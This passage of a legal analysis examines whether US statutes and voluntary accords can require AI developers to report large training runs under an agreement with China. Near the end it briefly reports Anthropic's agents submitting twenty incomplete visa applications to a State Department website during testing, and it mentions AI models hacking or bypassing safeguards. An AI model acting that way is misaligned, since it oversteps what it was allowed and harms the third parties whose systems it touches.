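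| IEEPA | A foreign interest in the property, and a declared emergency | Poor | Permanent, with yearly renewal of each emergency |
| Export Control Reform Act | An export, or a transfer abroad, of a controlled item | Poor, except for what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals | Permanent |

### Clear authorization after Learning Resources

Any new reporting rule under these statutes would have to pass the kind of textual analysis the Supreme Court used in *Learning Resources*, the 2026 tariff case. IEEPA lets the President "regulate" imports, and the government argued that this includes imposing tariffs. Six Justices disagreed. According to the Congressional Research Service, they found that none of the words around "regulate", such as "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", lets the President raise revenue, and that Congress mentions taxes separately when it means to authorize them.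 In their view, a tariff differs "in kind, not degree" from the other powers on the list.

This reasoning favors reporting duties that stay within IEEPA's subject matter. Demanding records is a normal part of investigating, and the statute expressly provides for it. The Court also described the listed verbs as tools for sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". That description covers a cloud company with Chinese customers but not a developer training a model in the United States for its own use.

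The same six Justices split evenly over the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for action of extraordinary economic or political significance. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, thought the doctrine ruled out the tariffs, especially because the power to tax belongs to Congress. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough without it. Jackson added, citing the committee reports, that Congress meant IEEPA to be used for freezing and controlling foreign property.

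Gorsuch and Barrett also disagreed about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's power by requiring a clear statement, while Barrett treats it as a way of finding the most natural meaning of a statute in context. In a close case about AI, a judge who followed Gorsuch might reject a plausible reading that a judge who followed Barrett would accept.

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, thought tariffs were an ordinary way to regulate imports and IEEPA was clear enough to satisfy the doctrine. He also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs statutes at all, because Congress may give the President broader power abroad than at home. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of his opinion, so the exception's status is unsettled.

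The government would want to use Kavanaugh's argument in a case about an AI agreement. It would work better for IEEPA or export controls than for the Defense Production Act, which is mainly about domestic industry. Using a domestic statute to keep a promise to China does not obviously make it a foreign affairs statute.

A reporting rule like the 2024 proposal might not raise a major question. The Court has applied the doctrine to actions with enormous costs, such as canceling student loans, and to agencies that found an "unheralded power" in an old statute. The proposal's fifteen companies and 5,000 hours of paperwork are very small by comparison. Developers would say that AI is now one of the country's most important industries and that Congress has debated the subject for years without requiring these reports. That argument has some force, but section 705 expressly mentions reports, which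 gives the government a response under both Roberts's and Kagan's approaches.

The remote access rule is more vulnerable. In 2000 the Supreme Court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, partly because the agency had long said it lacked that power and Congress had legislated on that assumption. Commerce has also changed its position on whether its statute covers a whole industry. On the other hand, a rule aimed at Chinese companies' access to American chips is closely tied to foreign affairs.

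### Who decides what the statute means

Until 2024, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A federal agency had required some herring boat owners to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, under a statute that let the agency put observers on the boats but did not clearly say that those owners had to pay. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently since soon after Congress passed the statute.

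An agency can still win if Congress gave it discretion, and the Court recognized that words like "appropriate" sometimes do this. A judge should then check only whether the agency stayed within the limits of its discretion and reasoned properly. Section 705 uses the phrase "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", so Commerce would have considerable room to choose thresholds, deadlines and questions. A judge would still decide independently whether a training report relates to administering the Defense Production Act.

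Congress exempted Commerce's export control work from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to agency action. A company challenging Commerce's reading of the export control statute would therefore have to argue that the Department had acted wholly outside its powers, which is harder to prove than a misreading. Under *Loper Bright*, which interpreted that Act, the reading would otherwise get little weight, because the Department used to advise the opposite on remote access. The limits of the export control statute are therefore harder to enforce against the government in court, even though it has the weaker textual support for regulating compute.

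### Reading a statute to fit an agreement

The government might also argue that a court should read an unclear statute in a way that lets the United States keep its international promises. This rule comes from *Murray v. Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804), in which a US Navy captain had seized a ship under a statute that barred Americans from trading with France. The ship's owner was born in Connecticut but had become a Danish subject. Chief Justice John Marshall read the statute as not covering him, and wrote that courts should never read an act of Congress to violate international law "if any other possible construction remains".

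The Court applied the rule to an executive agreement in *Weinberger v. Rossi* (1982). A 1968 agreement with the Philippines gave Filipinos preference for jobs at US bases there. In 1971 Congress banned discrimination against Americans in such jobs unless a "treaty" allowed it. The Court unanimously read "treaty" to include executive agreements. A narrower reading would have put the United States in breach of agreements already in force, and the Court found no sign that Congress had wanted that.

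This case helps the government because it means an executive agreement can influence how a judge reads a statute. But in both cases the rule kept a statute from interfering with an international obligation. The government did not use it to gain a power over private parties that the statute did not otherwise give. If a judge decides that IEEPA does not cover domestic training runs, that reading does not force the United States to break its promise, because Congress can still pass another law.

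A later executive agreement also can't change what a statute means. Congress wrote section 705 in 1950 and IEEPA in 1977, and if an agreement signed decades later could change their meaning, a President could enlarge old statutes by making promises abroad. When *Learning Resources* reached the Supreme Court, the administration had already negotiated trade deals around the tariffs, but the majority still decided the case on the text of IEEPA.

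The rule might help the government on a smaller point, such as whether it may share with China information that it lawfully holds. But the agreement would have to be binding, because a nonbinding text like the San Francisco Declaration creates no obligation for a court to protect.

### Reports and training caps

An agreement might go further and promise that neither country's developers will train a model above a certain size. Such a cap is easy to confuse with a reporting requirement because both use a threshold such as 10^26 operations, but a cap prohibits the training run instead of requiring the developer to tell the government about it. None of the three statutes comes close to authorizing a general cap on training in the United States.

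Section 705 covers only information. Another part of the Defense Production Act lets the President direct the distribution of materials, so he might try to limit training by rationing chips. To control distribution in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. Those findings would justify moving chips from a developer to the armed forces, but a training cap would leave the chips with the developer and limit how it used them. H.R. 7688 would limit this power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

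The President could use IEEPA to stop a foreign company from training a model on US servers, and export controls can limit how many chips reach foreign data centers. Neither gives the President obvious power over a US developer's domestic training run. A cap on domestic training would also raise a major question under almost any reading of the major questions doctrine, because it would decide how far one of the country's largest industries could develop.

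In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The article does not give the legal basis, and a temporary order to one company would be weak support for a standing limit on the whole industry.

Depending on how it is drafted, a reporting rule can be hard to distinguish from a licensing rule. The 2024 proposal would have required companies to report training runs planned for the next six months, but they could have started without waiting for an answer. A rule that made developers wait for approval would be a licensing system, and the President would need a statute authorizing one.

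### Bills in Congress

A new statute would avoid most of these problems, but Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, and Lau and colleagues mention none in their November review. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would impose duties on transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. None had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a June 25 bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities.

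Two proposals have developed since October. Under one, a draft bill that Anthropic has shown members of Congress, developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and publish reports on new models. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk. Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the rules in the framework behind the draft apply only to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

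The other proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Trahan is rewriting. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would widen the duty to report incidents. It would also set rules on disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI models largely without people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

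Neither proposal, as these accounts describe it, would require a routine report on the compute used in each large training run. The disclosure rules on recursive self-improvement come closest because they concern how developers build new models. So an agreement on training runs would probably need another clause even if one of the bills passed.

The new Congress that meets in January will have Democratic majorities and face a Republican President. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for rules on the most advanced models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Limits on chip exports could come sooner, because lawmakers are trying to attach them to the annual defense bill before the current Congress ends. One draft would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote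 access to them. The ban would give part of the November rule a firmer legal basis, but it would not require US developers to report domestic training runs.

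## Objections a firm could raise to a reporting rule

If the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring AI developers to report their large training runs so that the President could keep a promise to another government, a developer would probably first argue that no statute authorizes the rule. If that failed, it could still argue that the rule is unconstitutional or challenge how the Department made it. These objections are weak against a duty to send an agency a few figures in confidence. They are much stronger if the developer must also admit inspectors or publish its report, or if the government plans to send the report abroad.

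### Constitutional rights and international agreements

The government cannot answer a constitutional objection by pointing to the agreement. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the cases of two women whom military courts had tried without a jury for killing their husbands, American servicemen stationed in England and Japan. The government defended the trials as a way of carrying out its agreements with the two countries. Justice Hugo Black answered that no agreement with a foreign nation can give any branch of government power "free from the restraints of the Constitution." Black wrote for four Justices, one short of a majority, but the Court has since repeated the sentence as settled law, including in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), when it struck down a ban on signs criticizing foreign governments near their embassies in Washington.

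The clearest ruling on executive agreements is the United States Court of Claims' *Seery v. United States* (1955). Maria Jeritza Seery, a US citizen, owned a lakeside estate in Austria that the US Army took for an officers' club in July 1945. When she visited in 1948, the houses were badly damaged and nearly all the furniture, silver and paintings were gone. By then the United States had paid Austria about 308 million schillings, roughly $15 million, to settle all such claims, and Austria had agreed to deal with the owners.

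The government argued that this agreement ended her claim for compensation. The court held that an executive agreement "cannot impair Constitutional rights". It also thought it incongruous for the executive alone to withdraw Congress's consent to such lawsuits. The ruling let her claim continue but awarded her nothing. The Supreme Court has never adopted this holding, and in *Dames & Moore* it left open whether the government owed compensation for suspending claims.

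*Seery* helps a developer only if it has a constitutional right to begin with, which is the harder question for most reporting duties.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. If a law dictates what someone must say, courts normally apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government seldom succeeds. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection.

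The test that is easiest for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. AEI, a think tank, notes that Justice Clarence Thomas wants the Court to reconsider the test.

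Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, have recently had to decide how far these lighter tests extend to corporate reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court of appeals considered a law that made large social media companies report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, misinformation and other kinds of content. It held that this would make a company express its views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" and applied strict scrutiny, which the state did not claim the law could meet. The court did not decide whether the state could require companies to submit their terms of service and describe in general how they enforced them.

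On November 9, 2026, the same court ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the judges divided up the duties:

- Companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as commercial speech and let the duty stand.
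- The duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers probably fails, because it concerns other people's conduct and a company would often have to estimate.
- The duty to publish an assessment of climate-related financial risk also probably fails, because it requires predictions and value judgments on a contested subject.

By this reasoning, a developer would have trouble objecting to a report on how many operations a training run used or when it started. It would have a better objection to a question about how its models might endanger the public in five years. A cloud company could object to describing its customers' training runs if it would have to guess. Test results, which the 2024 proposed rule also covered, fall in between because they record what happened, but someone has to judge which behavior counts as dangerous.

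The climate ruling was a 2–1 decision on whether to block the laws while the case continues, so it is not final. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked the emissions reports too, reasoning that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. A developer could argue that the reason for treating emissions figures as commercial speech does not apply to training reports, because Commerce would keep the training reports confidential and they would inform no investor or customer.

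The government would answer that confidential filings raise less concern than public statements. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to filing its holdings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because only the Commission would see them. This seems the better view, because if every confidential filing had to survive strict scrutiny, companies could challenge much of what they now send to tax and safety agencies.

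The closest AI case concerns publication. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems, and xAI sued to block it. The trial judge refused in March 2026, applying intermediate scrutiny to the speech claim. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the appeals judges seemed skeptical of xAI on November 18 and cited the court's rulings on climate and drug-price disclosure. They had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

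### Searches and inspections

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it gives companies little protection against reporting duties. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), banks challenged a rule that made them report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because the reports were limited in scope, described clearly enough, and related to a problem Congress had reasonably identified. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court has applied a similarly loose standard to agencies' demands for company records, which requires that the agency have authority to ask, the demand be definite, and the information be reasonably relevant.

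Courts would almost certainly accept the scope of a rule requiring quarterly reports on training runs above a fixed threshold, but they might reject a demand for "all records relating to model development" because it has no clear limit.

The Supreme Court treated inspections differently from record-keeping in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Hotel owners challenged a city ordinance that let police examine guest registers at any time and punished refusal with up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the inspection provision by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before facing punishment. It left in place the duty to keep the registers.

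The government can avoid this problem if inspectors use a subpoena that the company can contest, or get a warrant when it refuses. The chemical weapons rules already work this way. The government could also claim that AI development is a "closely regulated" industry, in which officials may sometimes inspect without a warrant. But in *Patel* the Supreme Court listed only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards) and refused to add hotels, which cities have licensed for centuries. AI developers have a much shorter history of regulation.

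*Patel* could block surprise inspections of data centers but would not affect written reports. A company also cannot refuse to report by invoking the right against self-incrimination, because only individuals have that right.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property protected by this rule. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and the law let the agency use some of the data in evaluating competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public.

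The result depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing those data contrary to the guarantee could be a taking. There was no such guarantee before 1972, and after 1978 Monsanto submitted its data knowing the conditions.

The takings objection hardly threatens confidential reports, because an agency that keeps a developer's figures secret has not destroyed the secret. It could threaten a rule under which the agency publishes the figures. The government would argue from *Monsanto* that developers would know the rule before submitting their data, as Monsanto did after 1978. Developers have a good reply in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers. The Court explained there that Monsanto had received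 a valuable government benefit, a license to sell dangerous chemicals, in exchange for its data. Selling raisins was not a benefit of that kind, and training a model probably isn't one either. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand, on the ground that it would take the manufacturers' trade secrets.

The developer would have to prove that it has a trade secret, though. xAI made a takings claim against California's AB 2013. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets but faulted the company's "generalized, abstract" pleading. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* notes that the Ninth Circuit requires plaintiffs to identify trade secrets precisely enough to separate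 them from general knowledge in the field. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which made the burden on xAI look less serious. Total compute may be even harder to defend as a secret than a dataset, but the way a developer arranged a training run could be quite valuable to a rival.

### Notice, comment and the foreign affairs exception

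Agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules to the extent that they involve a "foreign affairs function" of the United States. An agency carrying out an agreement on AI might want to use this exemption. Courts have sometimes accepted it, as a federal appeals court did in 1985 for limits on textile imports that were closely tied to trade negotiations.

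Other courts read the foreign affairs exemption narrowly, since almost any rule on immigration or trade affects foreigners. Some ask whether public comment would have "definitely undesirable international consequences", and others ask whether the rule clearly and directly involves foreign affairs. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Even if a court accepted that, the declaration would not cover a report on a training run in Texas, because the report does not cross a border.

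The exemption may not matter, because the answer also depends on the statute:

- *Defense Production Act.* The Act has its own requirement of at least thirty days for comment. Officials can postpone this only for a temporary rule in urgent and compelling circumstances, so calling the subject foreign affairs would not help them.
- *Export Control Reform Act.* Rules under this Act are exempt from the ordinary notice requirement, so the November rule on remote access could take effect while comments were still open.
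- *IEEPA.* The ordinary requirement applies, but Treasury usually invokes the foreign affairs exemption for its sanctions rules.

A firm could also object under the Paperwork Reduction Act. An agency that wants the same information from ten or more people or firms needs approval from the White House budget office and must display a control number. Nobody can be penalized for ignoring a request that lacks a valid number. The budget office treats any general rule as covering at least ten people, so Commerce would need approval even if only eight developers crossed its reporting threshold.

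Winning on procedure usually only delays a rule, because the agency can correct the mistake and issue it again.

### Who can sue, and what a court can order

A plaintiff in federal court needs *standing*, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A developer that has to file reports has such an injury because compliance costs money. A trade association can usually sue for its members. A citizen who dislikes sharing information with China would probably lack standing, as Senator Paul did when he challenged the tax agreements.

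The developer also needs a law that lets it sue, and the agreement itself would rarely be one. Schaefer (2024), in *Self-Executing International Agreements and Private Rights of Action*, argues that courts should look for the intent of the President and Congress, and that one sign of that intent is whether the agreement sends disputes to an international body. Congress can also settle the matter expressly, as it did when it approved the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada and barred everyone except the United States from basing a claim or defense on it. If an AI agreement promised that each government would protect the other's reports, a US developer probably couldn't sue to enforce the promise. It would have to rely on the Constitution or a US statute.

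A developer that sues must keep reporting or risk penalties unless a judge grants a preliminary injunction. The speech claim helps the developer get one, because courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm. A takings claim helps much less, because the normal remedy is compensation.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone, and that an injunction should go no further than giving the plaintiffs complete relief. If one developer won an injunction, the others would still have to report. This limit matters less for a rule that covers about fifteen companies than for one that covers millions of people, since each company can afford to sue.

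The Court left open whether judges can still set aside an entire rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, as lower courts have long done. The Defense Production Act appears to exclude that form of review, so judges may not be able to do this for a rule issued under it. Judges can also block part of a rule. In the climate case, the appeals court sent the emissions law back to the trial judge to decide whether the rest could stand without the duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions. A court could similarly block a training-run rule's questions about future risk and keep its requirement to report figures.

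### Sending a report to a foreign government

A developer with no good objection to filing a report may still have a strong objection to the government disclosing its contents. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business data unless the disclosure is "authorized by law". An official who violates it faces up to a year in prison and loses their job.

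Companies cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, but they can ask a court to review whether a planned disclosure would violate it. The Supreme Court held this in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), after the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing its reports on minority hiring. The Court also held that an agency's regulation can authorize disclosure only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue that regulation.

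An agreement that Congress approved could authorize officials to send reports abroad if its terms covered those reports, but a sole executive agreement probably could not. The government would cite *Belmont* and *Pink* to argue otherwise, but those cases concerned state rules, not a federal statute, and no court appears to have decided the question.

The statute used to require the report may itself limit disclosure. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the President would have to make the national defense determination before officials sent confidential answers to Beijing. The Export Control Reform Act protects certain company information from *public* disclosure, so Commerce could argue that it allows confidential delivery to a foreign ministry. IEEPA has no general confidentiality clause, so the developer would have to rely on the Trade Secrets Act.

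In 2018 Congress let the committee that reviews foreign investment share companies' information with allied and partner governments, as far as national security requires and subject to confidentiality. A developer would cite this as evidence that Congress permits such sharing expressly when it wants it, and only with friendly governments. Unlike an agreement with Britain, one with China would not fit that model.

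Sharing the reports with China also revives the trade secret claim, because a Chinese agency could pass the information to the developer's competitors. If Commerce had promised confidentiality when it collected the reports, the developer would resemble Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. Under *Seery*, a later agreement could not cancel its right to compensation. Commerce could weaken the claim by stating in the original rule that it might share reports with named governments. It could also send only totals, such as the number of US training runs above 10^26 operations. With so few developers, though, a foreign analyst might work out whose runs they were.

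To keep its report from reaching China, a developer would have to sue before the transfer but after the threat had become concrete. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists lacked standing because their fear that the government would intercept their calls with people abroad was too speculative. A developer's general worry that its report might someday reach Beijing could fail for the same reason. Once officials have sent the report, no US court can make China return it. Agencies normally have to warn a company before releasing its confidential data in response to a public records request, but that rule does not cover transfers to foreign governments. Developers would therefore have good reason to use the comment period to demand advance notice of any transfer.

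## Voluntary accords, contracts and licence conditions

A government that cannot order companies to report can still ask them to. Companies often agree because they want something from the government or worry about what it might do if they refuse. The leading court decision on such arrangements concerns steel.

### The steel letters

Steel imports into the United States grew more than tenfold between 1958 and 1968, mostly from Japan and Western Europe, and members of Congress proposed mandatory quotas. The executive branch thought quotas would invite retaliation and that formal agreements would cause political trouble for the foreign governments, so State Department officials dealt directly with the foreign steelmakers. In 1968 the Japanese and European producers' associations wrote to the Secretary of State that they intended to limit their shipments for three years, and in 1972 they extended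 the limits through 1974. The limits for 1972 were about 6.5 million short tons for the Japanese producers and about 8 million for the Europeans. The producers wrote that they assumed the United States would not restrict their steel in the meantime.

Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, sued, arguing that the State Department had regulated foreign commerce without the public hearings and other procedures in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. In *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Henry A. Kissinger* (1974), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government.

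Judge Carl McGowan agreed that the President could not have imposed quotas without following a statute. But the letters were not presented as enforceable, and the executive had "no sanctions to invoke" if the producers shipped more. He compared the arrangement to what all Presidents do when they warn an industry that they will use their existing powers, or ask for new ones, unless it changes course. The government won here because it had not claimed any power to enforce the promises, whereas in the potato case it had lost when it tried to collect damages for a broken one.

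Judge Harold Leventhal dissented, arguing that the letters were negotiated bargains with the same economic effect as quotas, and that the executive had avoided the hearings at which steel buyers could have objected. He also doubted that the promises lacked force. When Japanese producers exceeded their limit for 1969, they accepted a lower limit for 1970 to make up for it. Leventhal asked what would happen if the President told customs officials to turn away the excess steel. Judge John Danaher, who joined the majority, answered that this had not happened and that the government had only been "jawboning".

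The decision therefore protects an arrangement only while compliance is voluntary. McGowan's reasoning would not support a Commerce Department fine against a developer that broke a promise to report its training runs.

A voluntary accord would not protect companies from antitrust law either. Consumers Union had dropped its antitrust claim, so the court did not decide whether the producers had illegally agreed to restrict supply. Congress later shielded them by statute. Developers that agreed with each other to limit training would face a similar antitrust risk, while a developer that sent its own figures to an agency would face much less.

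### What the White House Accord asks for

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company committed to four layers of oversight:

- *Internal controls* that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
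- *An internal team* that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
- *An independent external auditor or evaluator* that assesses the same controls.
- *An independent committee of the board* that receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

These reports go to the company's own board. Nothing in the four layers requires a company to tell the government how much compute it used or when a training run began.

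The Accord is not an international agreement, and it is probably not a contract either, because the government promised nothing in return and nobody seems to have intended legal obligations. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text says it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into laws and regulations. No statute backs the Accord or sets a penalty for breaking it. Outsiders would also struggle to judge compliance, because the Accord specifies neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

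President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, 2024). He still used the Defense Production Act to obtain reports on training runs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

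### Changes since October

On October 4 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. Its report is due 120 days later, around February 1, 2027. According to media accounts cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter would have it consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

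Clayton has linked that idea to an incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted twenty incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. He says in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) that the government told Anthropic to help the affected organizations and patch their systems. He also wants the companies to act on their promises under the Accord. Any future duty to report incidents would not necessarily cover ordinary training runs.

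The Accord became more specific on December 3, when administration officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to set minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The White House did not announce a penalty for missing these dates or a requirement to report to the government on compute.

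### Is there already a licensing system?

An executive order of June 2, 2026, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models. According to PPC Land, the signed order set a period of 30 days, down from 90 in a leaked draft. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify.

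In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its evidence is mostly the order of events:

1. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access.
2. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news".
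3. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.
4. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it.

The Center concludes that the President now decides when companies may release powerful models, although Congress never explicitly gave him that authority. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but worries that officials could secretly favor friendly companies.

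The administration gives a different account. The June order states that its framework section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). After the September meeting, Trump said the executives had agreed on "self-regulation" and described the Justice Department and the FBI as the regulation that already exists (Associated Press, *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

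The Center has a good case that OpenAI did not feel free to refuse, but this does not make the arrangement illegal. McGowan's opinion allows officials to warn an industry that they may use powers they already have, and Commerce has power over exports. The Center's complaint is closer to Leventhal's dissent, which would have required the executive to use the public procedures Congress had set.

A developer would have a better argument if the warning relied on a power that Commerce lacks. It is uncertain how far export law lets the Department keep a model from users inside the United States. A developer could also cite *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress speech. But the developer would have to show coercion, which is difficult for a company that has publicly described its cooperation.

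### Ways to make a promise enforceable

The government can give a voluntary promise legal force by making it a condition of something the company wants, such as a contract or licence, or by punishing the company if it lies.

| Tool | Who can enforce it | If the company withdraws | Use for a promise to another country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement contract | The agency that buys, and sometimes whistleblowers | It loses the business | Good for suppliers, while the contract lasts |
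| Testing agreement | Usually nobody | The testing stops | Sharing results, if the company consents |
| Export license condition | Commerce | It can stop exporting, but conditions on shipped goods remain | Good for chips abroad, poor for training at home |
| Liability for false statements | Federal and state agencies, and sometimes investors | It can stay silent, but is liable for past statements | Good if companies make public pledges |

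A foreign government could not normally enforce any of these itself. It would depend on US officials to do so.

### Procurement contracts

In May 2026 the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). A similar contract could require a company to report its large training runs and to consent to officials sharing the figures with a named government. That consent would remove most of the company's objections under the Trade Secrets Act.

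*AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) is a good precedent for using contracts to pressure companies to follow a voluntary policy. In 1978 President Carter asked companies to follow voluntary limits on wages and prices, and then required companies that wanted large federal contracts to certify that they had complied. The D.C. Circuit upheld the certification requirement under a 1949 statute on economical and efficient government purchasing, reasoning that lower prices would save the government money.

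Several appeals courts later refused to let President Biden use the same statute to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A clause about the models that the government buys would therefore be easier to defend than one that covered all of a supplier's training to keep a promise to China. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists among Trump's achievements his July 2025 order against ideological bias in AI, which is limited to models that federal agencies use.

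If a supplier breaks a reporting clause, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract. A supplier that knowingly hides an important breach while billing the government risks triple damages under the False Claims Act, and an employee who knows about it can sue on the government's behalf. This liability is a much stronger threat than anything in the Accord.

A company can usually leave a federal contract by declining to renew it, though the government may retaliate. The Center for American Progress describes a dispute over Anthropic's defense contract that began in February 2026, in which the administration has fought in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The bigger problem for an international promise is that reporting terms in federal contracts would not cover a developer that has no such contracts.

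### Testing agreements

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda that gave the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Voluntary testing has already supported cooperation with another government. In November 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results.

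It would be less useful for reports on compute. Testers learn what a model can do, but not necessarily how many operations went into training it. A developer that stops cooperating has usually broken no law, and the government can only publicize the refusal or use some other power. Under some research agreements between federal laboratories and companies, a statute also bars the laboratory from disclosing the company's confidential information, so the developer would have to agree before officials could send its data abroad.

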